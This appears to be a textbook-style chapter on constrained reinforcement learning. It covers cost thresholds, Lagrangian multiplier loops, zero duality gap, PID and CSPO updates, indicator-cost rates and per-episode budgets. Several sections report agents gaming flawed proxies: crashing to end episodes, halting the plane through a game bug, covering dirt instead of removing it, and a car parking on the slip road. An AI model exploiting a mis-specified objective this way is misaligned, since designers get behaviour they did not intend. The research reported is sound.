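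An average also depends on which situations the agent meets. After Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with a budget of 2,000 tokens, its answers averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH, one of the four benchmarks, and 3,976 on AIME, a harder set of competition problems. They intended the model to spend more tokens on difficult questions, but the average over all four benchmarks was 2,462, over the budget. The test questions differed from those used in training, and the limit on each answer rose from 4,000 tokens in training to 32,000 in testing. A policy can therefore meet a threshold in training and break it on a harder mix of tasks.

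A threshold can also be impossible to meet. If the warehouse robot starts every run on a wet square, which has a cost of 1, no policy meets a threshold of 0.5. A Lagrangian algorithm will keep raising the multiplier, so the reward will matter less and less. Other thresholds can be met but are useless. If the robot starts on dry floor and every route to the dock crosses one wet square, it can meet a threshold of 0.5 by delivering on half its runs and staying parked on the rest. An operator might mistake this for a failure of training, although the robot has found the best policy the constraint allows.

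### Costs that change when an episode ends

Costs and rewards add up over an episode, so an agent may be able to improve its total by changing the episode's length. Roy and colleagues, drawing on work from 2018, warn that a bonus may lead an agent to prolong an episode, while a penalty may lead it to end the episode as soon as possible.

For example, a designer who wants quick deliveries might give the warehouse robot a cost of 1 for every step before the parcel arrives, with a threshold of 10. A delivery takes 30 steps, while driving into a wall takes 5 and ends the episode. If these are the only two options, the robot can meet the threshold only by crashing on at least four runs out of five, which brings the average cost down to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.

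Pan and colleagues found the opposite problem, again with a reward, in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents collected a high reward by exploiting a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues.

Roy and colleagues recommend indicator costs partly because a designer can demand the opposite behaviour by swapping the 0s and 1s. The term remains a penalty, whereas flipping the sign of the cost would turn it into a bonus. But using indicators does not by itself remove the incentive to crash, because the cost for late parcels is already an indicator.

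### Why further training can make a proxy worse

A flawed proxy often works well at first, and the occupancy measure helps explain why. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the polytope of achievable occupancies. Karwowski and colleagues describe training as a path that moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return also rises at first. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still increases the proxy but may decrease the true return.

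For example, a robot might have three options each minute: idle, cover dirt or remove dirt. Its sensor gives it 0 points for idling, 5 for covering dirt and 4 for removing it, but only removing dirt has any true value. The possible ways to divide its time form a triangle, where each corner represents spending all of it on one activity.

Suppose the robot starts by spending a third of its time each on covering dirt, removing dirt and idling, which earns 3 proxy points per minute. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves time from idling to the other two activities, with two thirds going to covering and one third to removing. Both the proxy and the true return rise until the robot no longer idles. It then spends 56% of its time covering dirt and 44% removing it, and earns 4.6 points per minute. From there it can gain points only by replacing removal with covering, so it ends up covering dirt all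 the time and removing none, for 5 points per minute.

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in grid worlds and other small artificial environments. They generated random true rewards and mixed in other random rewards to make proxies that differed from the true rewards by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often proxies written by people fail.

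They also propose a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, then projects the proxy's reward vector onto the space of achievable occupancies. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the projected vector. In the three-activity example, the angle is about 71° and the cut-off is about 3.5. The first stretch gains 3.7 per unit of distance and the second only 0.7, so training stops at the turn, where the robot removes the most dirt. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee against such falls no longer applies if the true angle is larger than the designer's estimate.

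Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents can also expose a flaw in a proxy. They constructed nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden.

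In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true objective was mainly a short average journey time. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway could keep their speed, but the stopped car never arrived. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have been enough either, because in most cases it was positive even when the larger agents did badly.

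The 2026 results don't repeat the experiment on network size, but one of them shows that an agent doesn't have to be especially capable to exploit a bad specification if the shortcut is simpler than the task. Osei's first agent, with only two hidden layers of 128 units, found the exploit easily because covering dirt takes a single action, whereas delivery requires finding dirt, picking it up, reaching the bin and dropping it there. Liu and colleagues also saw a sudden fall, but it happened during the training of one model and later reversed.

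### Can a wrong cost still be safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy reward could differ from the true reward and still be safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

That is, switching from π to π′ increases one return and decreases the other. They proved that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards avoid this only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, they concluded that other pairs of rewards that avoid it always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line. It also derives the first result from a more general theorem.

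The definition is strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to rule out a proxy, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers this standard clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also call their own definitions conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe only approximately or under limited optimisation.

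Costs offer an escape that rewards do not, because a constraint only has to exclude unacceptable policies and needn't rank the others correctly. Suppose the written cost c is at least as high as the true cost c* for every state and action. Occupancies are never negative, so for every policy

$$J_{c^*}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,c^*(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) = J_c(\pi).$$

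If the written cost function never understates the true cost, any policy that keeps the written cost value below d also keeps the true one below d. A designer who isn't sure where a puddle ends can therefore mark the surrounding squares as wet too, though the robot will then take longer routes and may have no feasible policy left. This works only for harms the designer has thought of, because a harm left out of the function has a written cost of 0, which is lower than its true cost.

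The inequality also assumes that the robot trains and works in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when an agent can choose from a large set of policies, an imperfect model of the environment will almost inevitably rank some of them in the wrong order. If floors in the simulator are less slippery than real ones, the robot may meet its threshold in training but slide into the puddle once deployed, even if the cost function exaggerates every harm.

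## Can the weights be found automatically?

A Lagrangian algorithm searches for the penalty weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. For the warehouse robot, it has to find the weight, about 0.30, at which the two routes score equally. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because it alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting the weight, or multiplier (the dual variable).

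### The loop, step by step

The algorithm starts with a multiplier λ at or near zero and repeats three steps. It trains the agent on the reward r − λ·c, runs the resulting policy to measure its cost value, and then moves the multiplier in proportion to the violation, with a step size β:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

The robot's threshold d is 2, and its cost value is 2.85 on the short route and 0 on the long one. The table shows the loop with a step size of 0.1, assuming the robot finds the best route in every round.

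| Round | Multiplier | Route | Cost value minus threshold | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.085 | Short | 0.85 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.171 | Short | 0.85 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.256 | Short | 0.85 | 0.341 |
| 5 | 0.341 | Long | −2 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.141 | Short | 0.85 | 0.227 |
| 7 | 0.227 | Short | 0.85 | 0.312 |
| 8 | 0.312 | Long | −2 | 0.112 |

Each round on the short route raises the multiplier by 0.085 and each round on the long route lowers it by 0.2, so over many rounds the robot takes the short route about 70% of the time. The best feasible policy takes it equally often, but no single round produces that policy. The robot always drives through the water if training stops after round 7, and never does if it stops after round 5.

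Training to completion in every round would take a lot of computation, so practical algorithms improve the policy only a little before each change to the multiplier. For example, in each of 500 rounds, Belouadah and colleagues let the agent take 20,000 steps, then update the policy and change the multiplier once.

### Why the right weights should exist

For any multiplier, let D(λ) be the highest score that a policy can reach on the Lagrangian:

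$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \; \big[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \big]$$

A feasible policy has a cost value of at most d, so the term after the minus sign is zero or negative and its score is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore never below the best feasible return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best feasible return. For the robot, D(0) is 9.04 and D(1) is 10.18. The minimum is 8.79, at a λ of 0.30. This equals the return of the best feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero.

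Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, and optimisation problems without such structure often have a gap. Their proof works with occupancy measures. For a single constraint, it runs roughly as follows:

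1. Let P(d) be the best return at threshold d. Take the best policies for two thresholds. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so some third policy has the average of the two occupancy measures.
2. Return and cost value are linear in occupancy, so the third policy has the average return and the average cost value. P at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, which makes P concave.
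3. A concave curve never rises above its tangent. If λ* is the slope of the tangent at d, then any policy π with cost value d′ satisfies J_R(π) ≤ P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d).
4. Rearranged, this means that no policy scores more than P(d) on the Lagrangian with multiplier λ*, so D(λ*) equals P(d).

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every constraint with some margin. Without that margin, the tangent in step 3 could be vertical, and no finite multiplier would work. An indicator cost with a threshold of zero fails the condition, because no policy has a negative cost. With this cost, the measured violation is also never below zero, so the algorithm can raise the multiplier but not lower it, and the multiplier will grow indefinitely if the agent keeps exploring. Some algorithms normalise their multipliers partly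 to limit this growth.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy, but real agents use neural networks of limited size. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. A discount factor γ of 0.99 therefore multiplies ε by 100 in this bound. They concede that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network would have trouble with the robot's 70:30 choice at the junction, because a single bell curve over steering angles is highest somewhere between the two routes.

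Their 2019 experiment used a grid with two bridges, a safe one and an unsafe one that gave a shorter route to the goal. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal, lost 1 per step, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each round exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they made only one small policy update per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When they merged many grid squares into a few coarse states, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

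This suggests that a designer needs only the right multipliers to turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning. Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent, in that varying the thresholds gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the weights.

### A task that no fixed weights can specify

Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They describe a monitoring problem with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2. In R1 or R2 it can stay or go back to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Time is measured as a long-run average, without discounting.

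R1 and R2 take up two thirds of the time, so R0 can have at most one third. An agent reaches this limit if it chooses between its two possible moves with equal probability at every step. In the long run, it must enter R1 as often as it leaves. It enters on half of its steps in R0 and leaves on half of its steps in R1, so it spends equal time in R0 and R1. The same argument applies to R2, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

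A designer could try to produce this behaviour with weights. The requirements are minimums, so the multipliers act as bonuses. A step earns 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. (The Lagrangian also subtracts a constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 from every step, which does not change which behaviour is best.) The agent cannot stay in R0, so it can be there at most every other step. Alternating between R0 and R1 earns an average of (1 + λ₁)/2 per step, and alternating between R0 and R2 earns (1 + λ₂)/2. Staying in R1 earns λ₁ per step, which is better than alternating between R0 and R1 if λ₁ exceeds 1. The table covers every case, including ties.

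| Multipliers | Policies that earn the most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Go back to R0 at every opportunity | R1 and R2 share half the time but need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 for ever | No time in R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 for ever | No time in R1 |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Keep to R0 and the region whose multiplier is 1 | No time in the other region |
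| Equal and above 1 | Stay for ever in R1 or in R2 | No time in R0, and each run neglects one region |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | The agent has no reason to prefer the right one |

Only the last row includes the policy the designer wants, but it also includes every other policy. An agent that stays in R1 forever earns 1 per step, the same as the agent with the coin.

This does not contradict the theorem. When both multipliers are 1, every policy has a Lagrangian score of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the largest share of time in R0 that any feasible policy can have. The highest score is 1/2 when both multipliers are 0, and 4/3 when they are 2 and 0. The minimum over all multipliers therefore equals the best feasible value, so the duality gap is zero. But knowing this value does not give the designer a policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of the constrained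 problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers. Policies that do not solve the constrained problem may maximise it too, and then finding one that does can be as hard as the original problem.

They expect this to happen often, for a reason that also applies to the warehouse robot. The weighted problem is unconstrained, so it has a deterministic solution. When a CMDP's optimal policies are all random, the best multipliers must therefore make at least one deterministic policy tie with the random ones. If the Lagrangian has only one best policy, the ordinary loop approaches it.

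### Giving the policy the multipliers as an input

A deterministic agent could solve the monitoring problem by repeating the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which also gives each place a third of the time. It would need memory, because it must stay in R1 on its first step there and leave on its second. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers as that memory.

Their policy takes both the state and the current multipliers as inputs. During training, the algorithm draws many combinations of states and multipliers and teaches the agent to maximise the weighted reward for each. The agent searches for the best multipliers only in operation. It starts with multipliers of zero, acts for a fixed number of steps, then raises the multiplier of each requirement that has fallen short and lowers the others. It keeps acting and adjusting the multipliers in this way for as long as it runs.

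The monitoring experiment used ten steps between updates and a step size of 0.5. Ten steps without a visit to R1 raise λ₁ by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and ten steps spent entirely in R1 lower it by about 0.33. The multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent's time in R1 has fallen short of the required third. Once λ₁ rises above both 1 and λ₂, the agent goes to R1 and stays until it has made up the shortfall. Although the policy in use at any moment is wrong, the agent spends a third of its time in R1 on average.

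The guarantee concerns this long-run behaviour. It again assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare. It also assumes that the measurements between updates are unbiased estimates of the current policy's long-run averages, though a variant of the theorem replaces this assumption with a suitable choice of the time between updates. The agent's run then meets every requirement with probability 1, and its expected average reward is within βB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far the reward for a requirement can be from its threshold in one step. This is stronger than the usual CMDP limit in one respect, because it applies to each individual run, not just to the average over runs. However, it permits long stretches of violation if the agent makes up for them later, which suits a patrol but not a requirement to avoid hitting people.

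In their larger experiment, also from 2021, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and the agent had no reward to maximise, so the experiment tests whether it meets the constraints but not how much reward it gives up to meet them.

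The remedy also requires the agent to measure its costs after deployment to keep the multipliers up to date, so the designer can't use a cost that exists only in the simulator. An alternative is to pick at random among all the policies from the ordinary loop, which gives the same long-run averages. For neural networks this would mean storing every version, since averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

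### Overshoot and oscillation

In the ordinary loop, the policy responds late to changes in the multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran this loop on the monitoring problem, with a small policy update in each round. Near the end, λ₁ rose above 1 at about round 382,000, but the agent did not switch to staying in R1 until about round 390,000 because it first had to relearn how. Meanwhile, the multiplier kept rising, which made the temporary violations larger than with their own method.

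Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use control theory to explain why violations recur in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Unless it hits zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum is largest at the end of a long period of violation, when the policy has already begun to improve. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the violations return. They add a term proportional to the current violation, which disappears when the violation does, and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. They reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to settings.

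*Saute RL* (2022) reports less success with this method, finding no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier even after considerable tuning. In a navigation task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with the extra terms and 16.7 without, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with them and at least 64 without. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher, a robot arm task. Both papers tested a method of their own against competitors, so neither comparison is independent.

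Newer results depend strongly on the task. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve algorithms on the nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. Compared with PPO with an ordinary multiplier, the extra terms raised the return on HalfCheetah from 1,841 to 2,798, with the cost within the threshold. On PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach targets, they lowered the return from 21.8 to 6.4. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still find oscillations and frequent violations with both kinds of update. They attribute these problems to parameter sensitivity and the delay. They propose a different controller and report average costs 67% lower and up to 74% fewer violations. The lower cost is an improvement only where the cost was previously above its threshold.

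### Step size and starting value

A designer who no longer chooses a penalty weight must still choose the multiplier's step size and starting value, and suitable values for both depend on the scale of the rewards and costs. If docking earned the warehouse robot 100 instead of 10, a multiplier with a step size of 0.1 would need 36 updates to pass the break-even point instead of 4, and the robot would drive through the water in all 36 rounds. A larger step size would shorten this period but make the multiplier swing more widely afterwards. Similarly, in the convergence result of Paternain and colleagues, halving the step size halves one part of the remaining error but doubles the bound on the number of rounds. Stooke and colleagues reduce the problem by making the update independent of the relative scales of reward and cost.

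Belouadah and colleagues trained PPO with an ordinary multiplier and varied the multiplier's starting value and step size. A high starting value often made the agent too cautious, while a low one could lead to long violations or an oscillating cost. Changing the step size also affected the stability of training. Their own method, CSPO, was less sensitive. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, but 0.1 lowered the return and left part of the allowance unused.

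CSPO adds a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the cost value is above the threshold. If the excess is 10 and changing the policy's parameters by one unit lowers the cost by 2, the parameters must move at least 5 units to bring the cost back to the threshold. If one unit lowers the cost by 10, one unit is enough and 5 would overshoot. CSPO therefore estimates how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters and makes the correction smaller where the change is steep. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of the excess that each correction is meant to remove. The correction vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it does not change which policies count as solutions.

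The table shows the average number of 20,000-step rounds the agents needed to get back under the threshold after a violation began. APPO, a 2023 method, adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier.

| Task | PPO with multiplier | With Stooke and colleagues' extra terms | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
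| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

With the ordinary multiplier, a typical violation on HalfCheetah lasted about half a million steps, which is harmless in a simulator but would matter a great deal on a physical robot. CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier on all nine tasks, although APPO was faster than CSPO on three. But CSPO had more violations than the ordinary multiplier on PointButton (104 against 83), and its return on HalfCheetah was 2,008, well below the best feasible competitor's 2,871.

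The comparison also favours CSPO somewhat. Belouadah and colleagues gave the ordinary multiplier the same starting value and step size on all nine tasks, but they set α to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. They also offer a rule that adjusts α according to the size of the violation. The rule controlled costs about as well as a well-chosen fixed α, but did not consistently match or improve on its returns. A designer who adopts CSPO therefore has one more number to consider, although it has a clear meaning and a limited range.

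Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider Lagrangian methods too sensitive to their parameters. They replace the multiplier loop with a fixed penalty factor on a curved function of the violation. Their theorem linking the method to the original problem requires this factor to be at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. The designer therefore still needs an upper estimate of the multipliers that the loop was supposed to find.

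### Cost estimates that are too low

Even a well-tuned multiplier relies on estimates of future cost. Most algorithms train a neural network, called a critic, to predict how much cost will follow an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that these predictions are systematically too low and that this is a major cause of violations during training.

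The bias comes from choosing the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9, below the true cost of 10. The critic then uses the low estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error.

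To check this, Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. They examined the method of Stooke and colleagues and CPO, which enforces the constraint inside each policy update instead of through a running multiplier. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated costs in the environments tested.

How much this harms a Lagrangian method depends on where the method uses the cost estimate. In CSPO, for instance, the multiplier is updated from the measured cost of recent episodes, so it keeps rising while the agent is over the threshold, whatever the critic predicts. The critic's error affects the policy update instead. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the agent would still rank its actions correctly, but it will misjudge them if the critic underestimates the cost of dangerous actions more than that of others.

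The proposed correction stores recently visited unsafe states and assigns an extra cost to states that resemble them. The algorithm increases this extra cost when the critic's estimates are below the measured values and reduces it when they are above. In eight simulated tasks, Gao and colleagues found far fewer violations than with existing methods, at similar or better returns in most cases. Adding a constant to the cost worked less well. It lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

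### What the loop takes as given

Better controllers and critics can bring an agent to its threshold faster and keep it there more steadily, but they cannot check whether the threshold or the cost function is right. If a designer doubles both the cost of a wet square and the threshold, the break-even multiplier halves and the best policy stays the same, so the choice of units doesn't matter. If the designer doubles the cost but forgets to double the threshold, the robot takes the short route on 35% of trips instead of 70%. The multiplier settles just as smoothly, and nothing in the training figures reveals the mistake. A settled multiplier gives only the exchange rate between return and cost at the chosen threshold. The designer still has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable.

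## Can a designer state rates or absolute limits instead of graded costs?

People often state requirements as rates, such as "stay out of the lava 99% of the time", or as absolute limits, such as "never hit anyone". Roy and colleagues argue that designers should specify rates directly. They write every cost as an indicator of whether an event occurs, and every threshold as the share of time in which it may occur. The algorithm finds the weights, and the designer has no graded costs to balance.

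### From a threshold to a rate

Dividing the threshold by the total occupancy Z turns it into a rate, just as a threshold of 2 out of 100 allowed the warehouse robot 2% of its discounted time in the water. In symbols, for an indicator cost,

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_C(\pi) &= \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event in } (s,a)] = Z \cdot P_\pi(\text{event}), \\
J_C(\pi) \le d &\iff P_\pi(\text{event}) \le d/Z .
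\end{aligned}
$$

P(event) is the probability that the event is happening at a randomly drawn step, where the discount makes earlier steps more likely to be drawn. The designer sets the threshold d/Z directly. Because it always lies between 0 and 1, the designer doesn't have to train an unconstrained agent first to find out which thresholds make sense.

The discount can distort this rate badly. Roy and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in their small arena, so Z is about 10 and the first seven steps carry more than half of the weight. A step in lava at time 40 would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the rate. In training, they use a plain average over a batch of recent steps, which avoids this distortion.

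Batch averaging creates a different problem, because an agent can lower its rate by making episodes longer. Suppose a trip takes 30 steps, 3 of them in lava, which is a rate of 10%. If the agent first waits for 270 steps on safe ground, the rate falls to 1%, although it still spends 3 steps in lava. Whether waiting is worthwhile for the agent depends on the time limit and how much it loses by arriving late. A designer who cares about damage per trip should limit the number of lava steps per trip instead.

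### One requirement at a time, then five at once

In 2022, Roy and colleagues tested the method in the arena on the three requirements from their grid search (marker, lava and energy) and two new ones, which limited the agent to spending at most 40% of its time off the ground and at most 1% above a speed limit. When they imposed one requirement at a time, agents met it and learned to reach the goal within 3 million training steps. The ban on lava slowed learning much more than the limit on jumping.

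They then imposed all five at once and trained for 10 million steps. The agent found a feasible policy but failed completely to reach the goal. An agent that stands still on safe ground, facing the marker and recharging, breaks none of the rules, but to learn to navigate it would have to break some of them for a while.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to navigate and met the other five limits. With a variant they call a bootstrap constraint, it learned the main task much faster. These runs used far less training than the grid search for penalty weights, which had failed with only three requirements. However, each evaluation covered ten episodes, so one failure changes the measured success rate by ten percentage points, and the results cannot confirm a rate of exactly 99%.

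They also tried the full method on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels, mountains and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. With four behavioural requirements and the bootstrap constraint, the agent succeeded, but training took up to 50 million steps.

### Normalised multipliers and the bootstrap constraint

If the agent needs a long time to discover the right behaviour, an ordinary multiplier may grow so large that each policy update does more harm than good. Roy and colleagues therefore turn the multipliers into shares of a fixed total. Each constraint k has a parameter z_k, which rises and falls as a multiplier would, and its weight is

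$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}} .$$

The constant a₀ corresponds to the main reward, whose weight is 1 minus the sum of the constraint weights. This keeps any weight from growing without limit, but a constraint can still outweigh the reward by any factor.

To test this, they trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's cost and reward estimates diverged and its performance collapsed, but training remained stable with normalised multipliers. One drawback of normalised multipliers is that they never reach zero, so the agent always gains a little by lowering a cost that is already within its limit. An ordinary multiplier can fall to zero, which removes that incentive.

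Normalisation also leaves very little weight for the main reward when many constraints are violated. Suppose a₀ is 0 and the parameters of five constraints have all risen to 3. Each constraint then has a weight of about 0.20 and the reward has about 0.01, so the agent has almost no reason to move towards the goal.

The success constraint gives the agent only a weak signal, because the agent learns nothing from it until it happens to reach the goal. The main reward in these tasks also includes small amounts for getting closer to the goal. The bootstrap constraint uses these by giving the main reward the larger of its own weight and the success constraint's weight. In the example, if the success constraint's parameter is also 3, the reward's weight rises from 0.008 to 0.165. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the success constraint's weight falls and the main reward returns to its own weight.

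### How much tuning comes back

Roy and colleagues describe specification with indicator costs as needing "minimal to no tuning". This is fair for the penalty weights, but the designer still has to write a detector for each event and choose its rate. The bootstrap constraint also needs a definition of success and a success rate. According to Roy and colleagues, a demanding rate gives priority to the task, while a lenient one only helps the agent to get started. Several settings differed between the two maps:

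| Setting | Arena | Larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Required success rate | 99% | 80% |
| Time allowed in lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Step size for the multipliers | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Steps between multiplier updates | 2,000 | 1 |
| Recent steps in each cost average | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The step sizes are closer than they look, because over 2,000 steps a multiplier's parameter can move by about 0.03 in the arena and about 0.1 on the larger map. But someone still had to find values that worked. In preliminary experiments, frequent updates based on many old samples made the multipliers overshoot considerably.

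In his 2024 thesis, Roy conceded that an indicator may not capture every aspect of behaviour and that the method makes training longer because the algorithm also has to find the weights. He still recommended constraints as the default way to specify rewards because, in his experience, designers save more time on redesign than they lose on training. He reports no measurement of designers' time.

An indicator also ignores severity. If a robot's cost is 1 for any contact with a person, brushing a sleeve counts the same as a collision at full speed. A designer can add a second indicator for contact above a certain force and give it a much lower allowed rate. Each limit is still easy to understand, but the designer must now get two detectors and two rates right, and the costs still don't distinguish levels of force within each category.

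### Limits that do not average over episodes

A rate is an average, so one disastrous episode can disappear among many harmless ones. Wachi and colleagues set out several formulations that avoid this, and newer work adds limits on the highest cost in a run. The main ones are:

| What the limit covers | Formula | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of every episode | $P_\pi\left(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\right) = 1$ | Cost function, discount factor, budget |
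| Chance of any violation | $P_\pi(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t) \le \delta$ | Set of unsafe states, acceptable probability |
| Cost at every step | $P_\pi(c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | Cost function, limit for each step |
| Highest cost in a run | $P_\pi(\max_t c(s_t) \le b) = 1$ | Cost function, limit on the peak |
| Every state the policy can reach | $c(s) \le b$ for every reachable $s$ | Cost function, limit for all states |

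The last two are equivalent, at least when there are finitely many states, and both apply the same limit at every step. A limit that changes over time is useful when, for instance, a car passes from one speed zone to another.

**A budget for every episode.** Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce this kind of limit by telling the agent how much of its budget remains. The remaining budget z starts at d and changes at every step according to

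$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma} .$$

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the same units as the next step's cost. The warehouse robot starts with a budget of 2, and z is 2.08 when it reaches the first wet square at step 4. The three wet squares reduce z to 1.09, 0.09 and −0.92, which puts the robot over budget. Once z is negative, the agent receives a penalty n at every step instead of its usual reward. The robot therefore takes the long route on every trip, and its return is 8.18 instead of the 8.79 it could get under a limit on average cost.

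An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the modified problem, since the constraint is now part of the environment. The budget is also an input to the policy, so the designer can train a single policy with many starting budgets and decide later how much cost to allow. This helps a designer who does not yet know the right threshold.

The designer again has to choose a number, the penalty n. In theory it should be infinite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the solutions for finite n approach the exact one as n grows. For the warehouse robot, the choice hardly matters because the long route is always dry. It does matter if the floor is slippery and, on one trip in 1,000, the robot skids into the puddle and exceeds its budget from step 10 onwards. No trip is then completely safe, so with an infinite penalty the robot's best policy is to stay parked. With a finite penalty, it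 drives if n is below about 90 and stays parked if n is higher, so n acts as a penalty weight.

**A limit on the chance of a violation.** On the slippery floor, a designer could instead accept a 0.1% chance of touching the water, which would allow the long route. Such limits are hard to enforce directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approach is to use an ordinary CMDP with an indicator cost, no discount and a threshold of δ. This keeps the chance of a violation at or below δ, because the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations.

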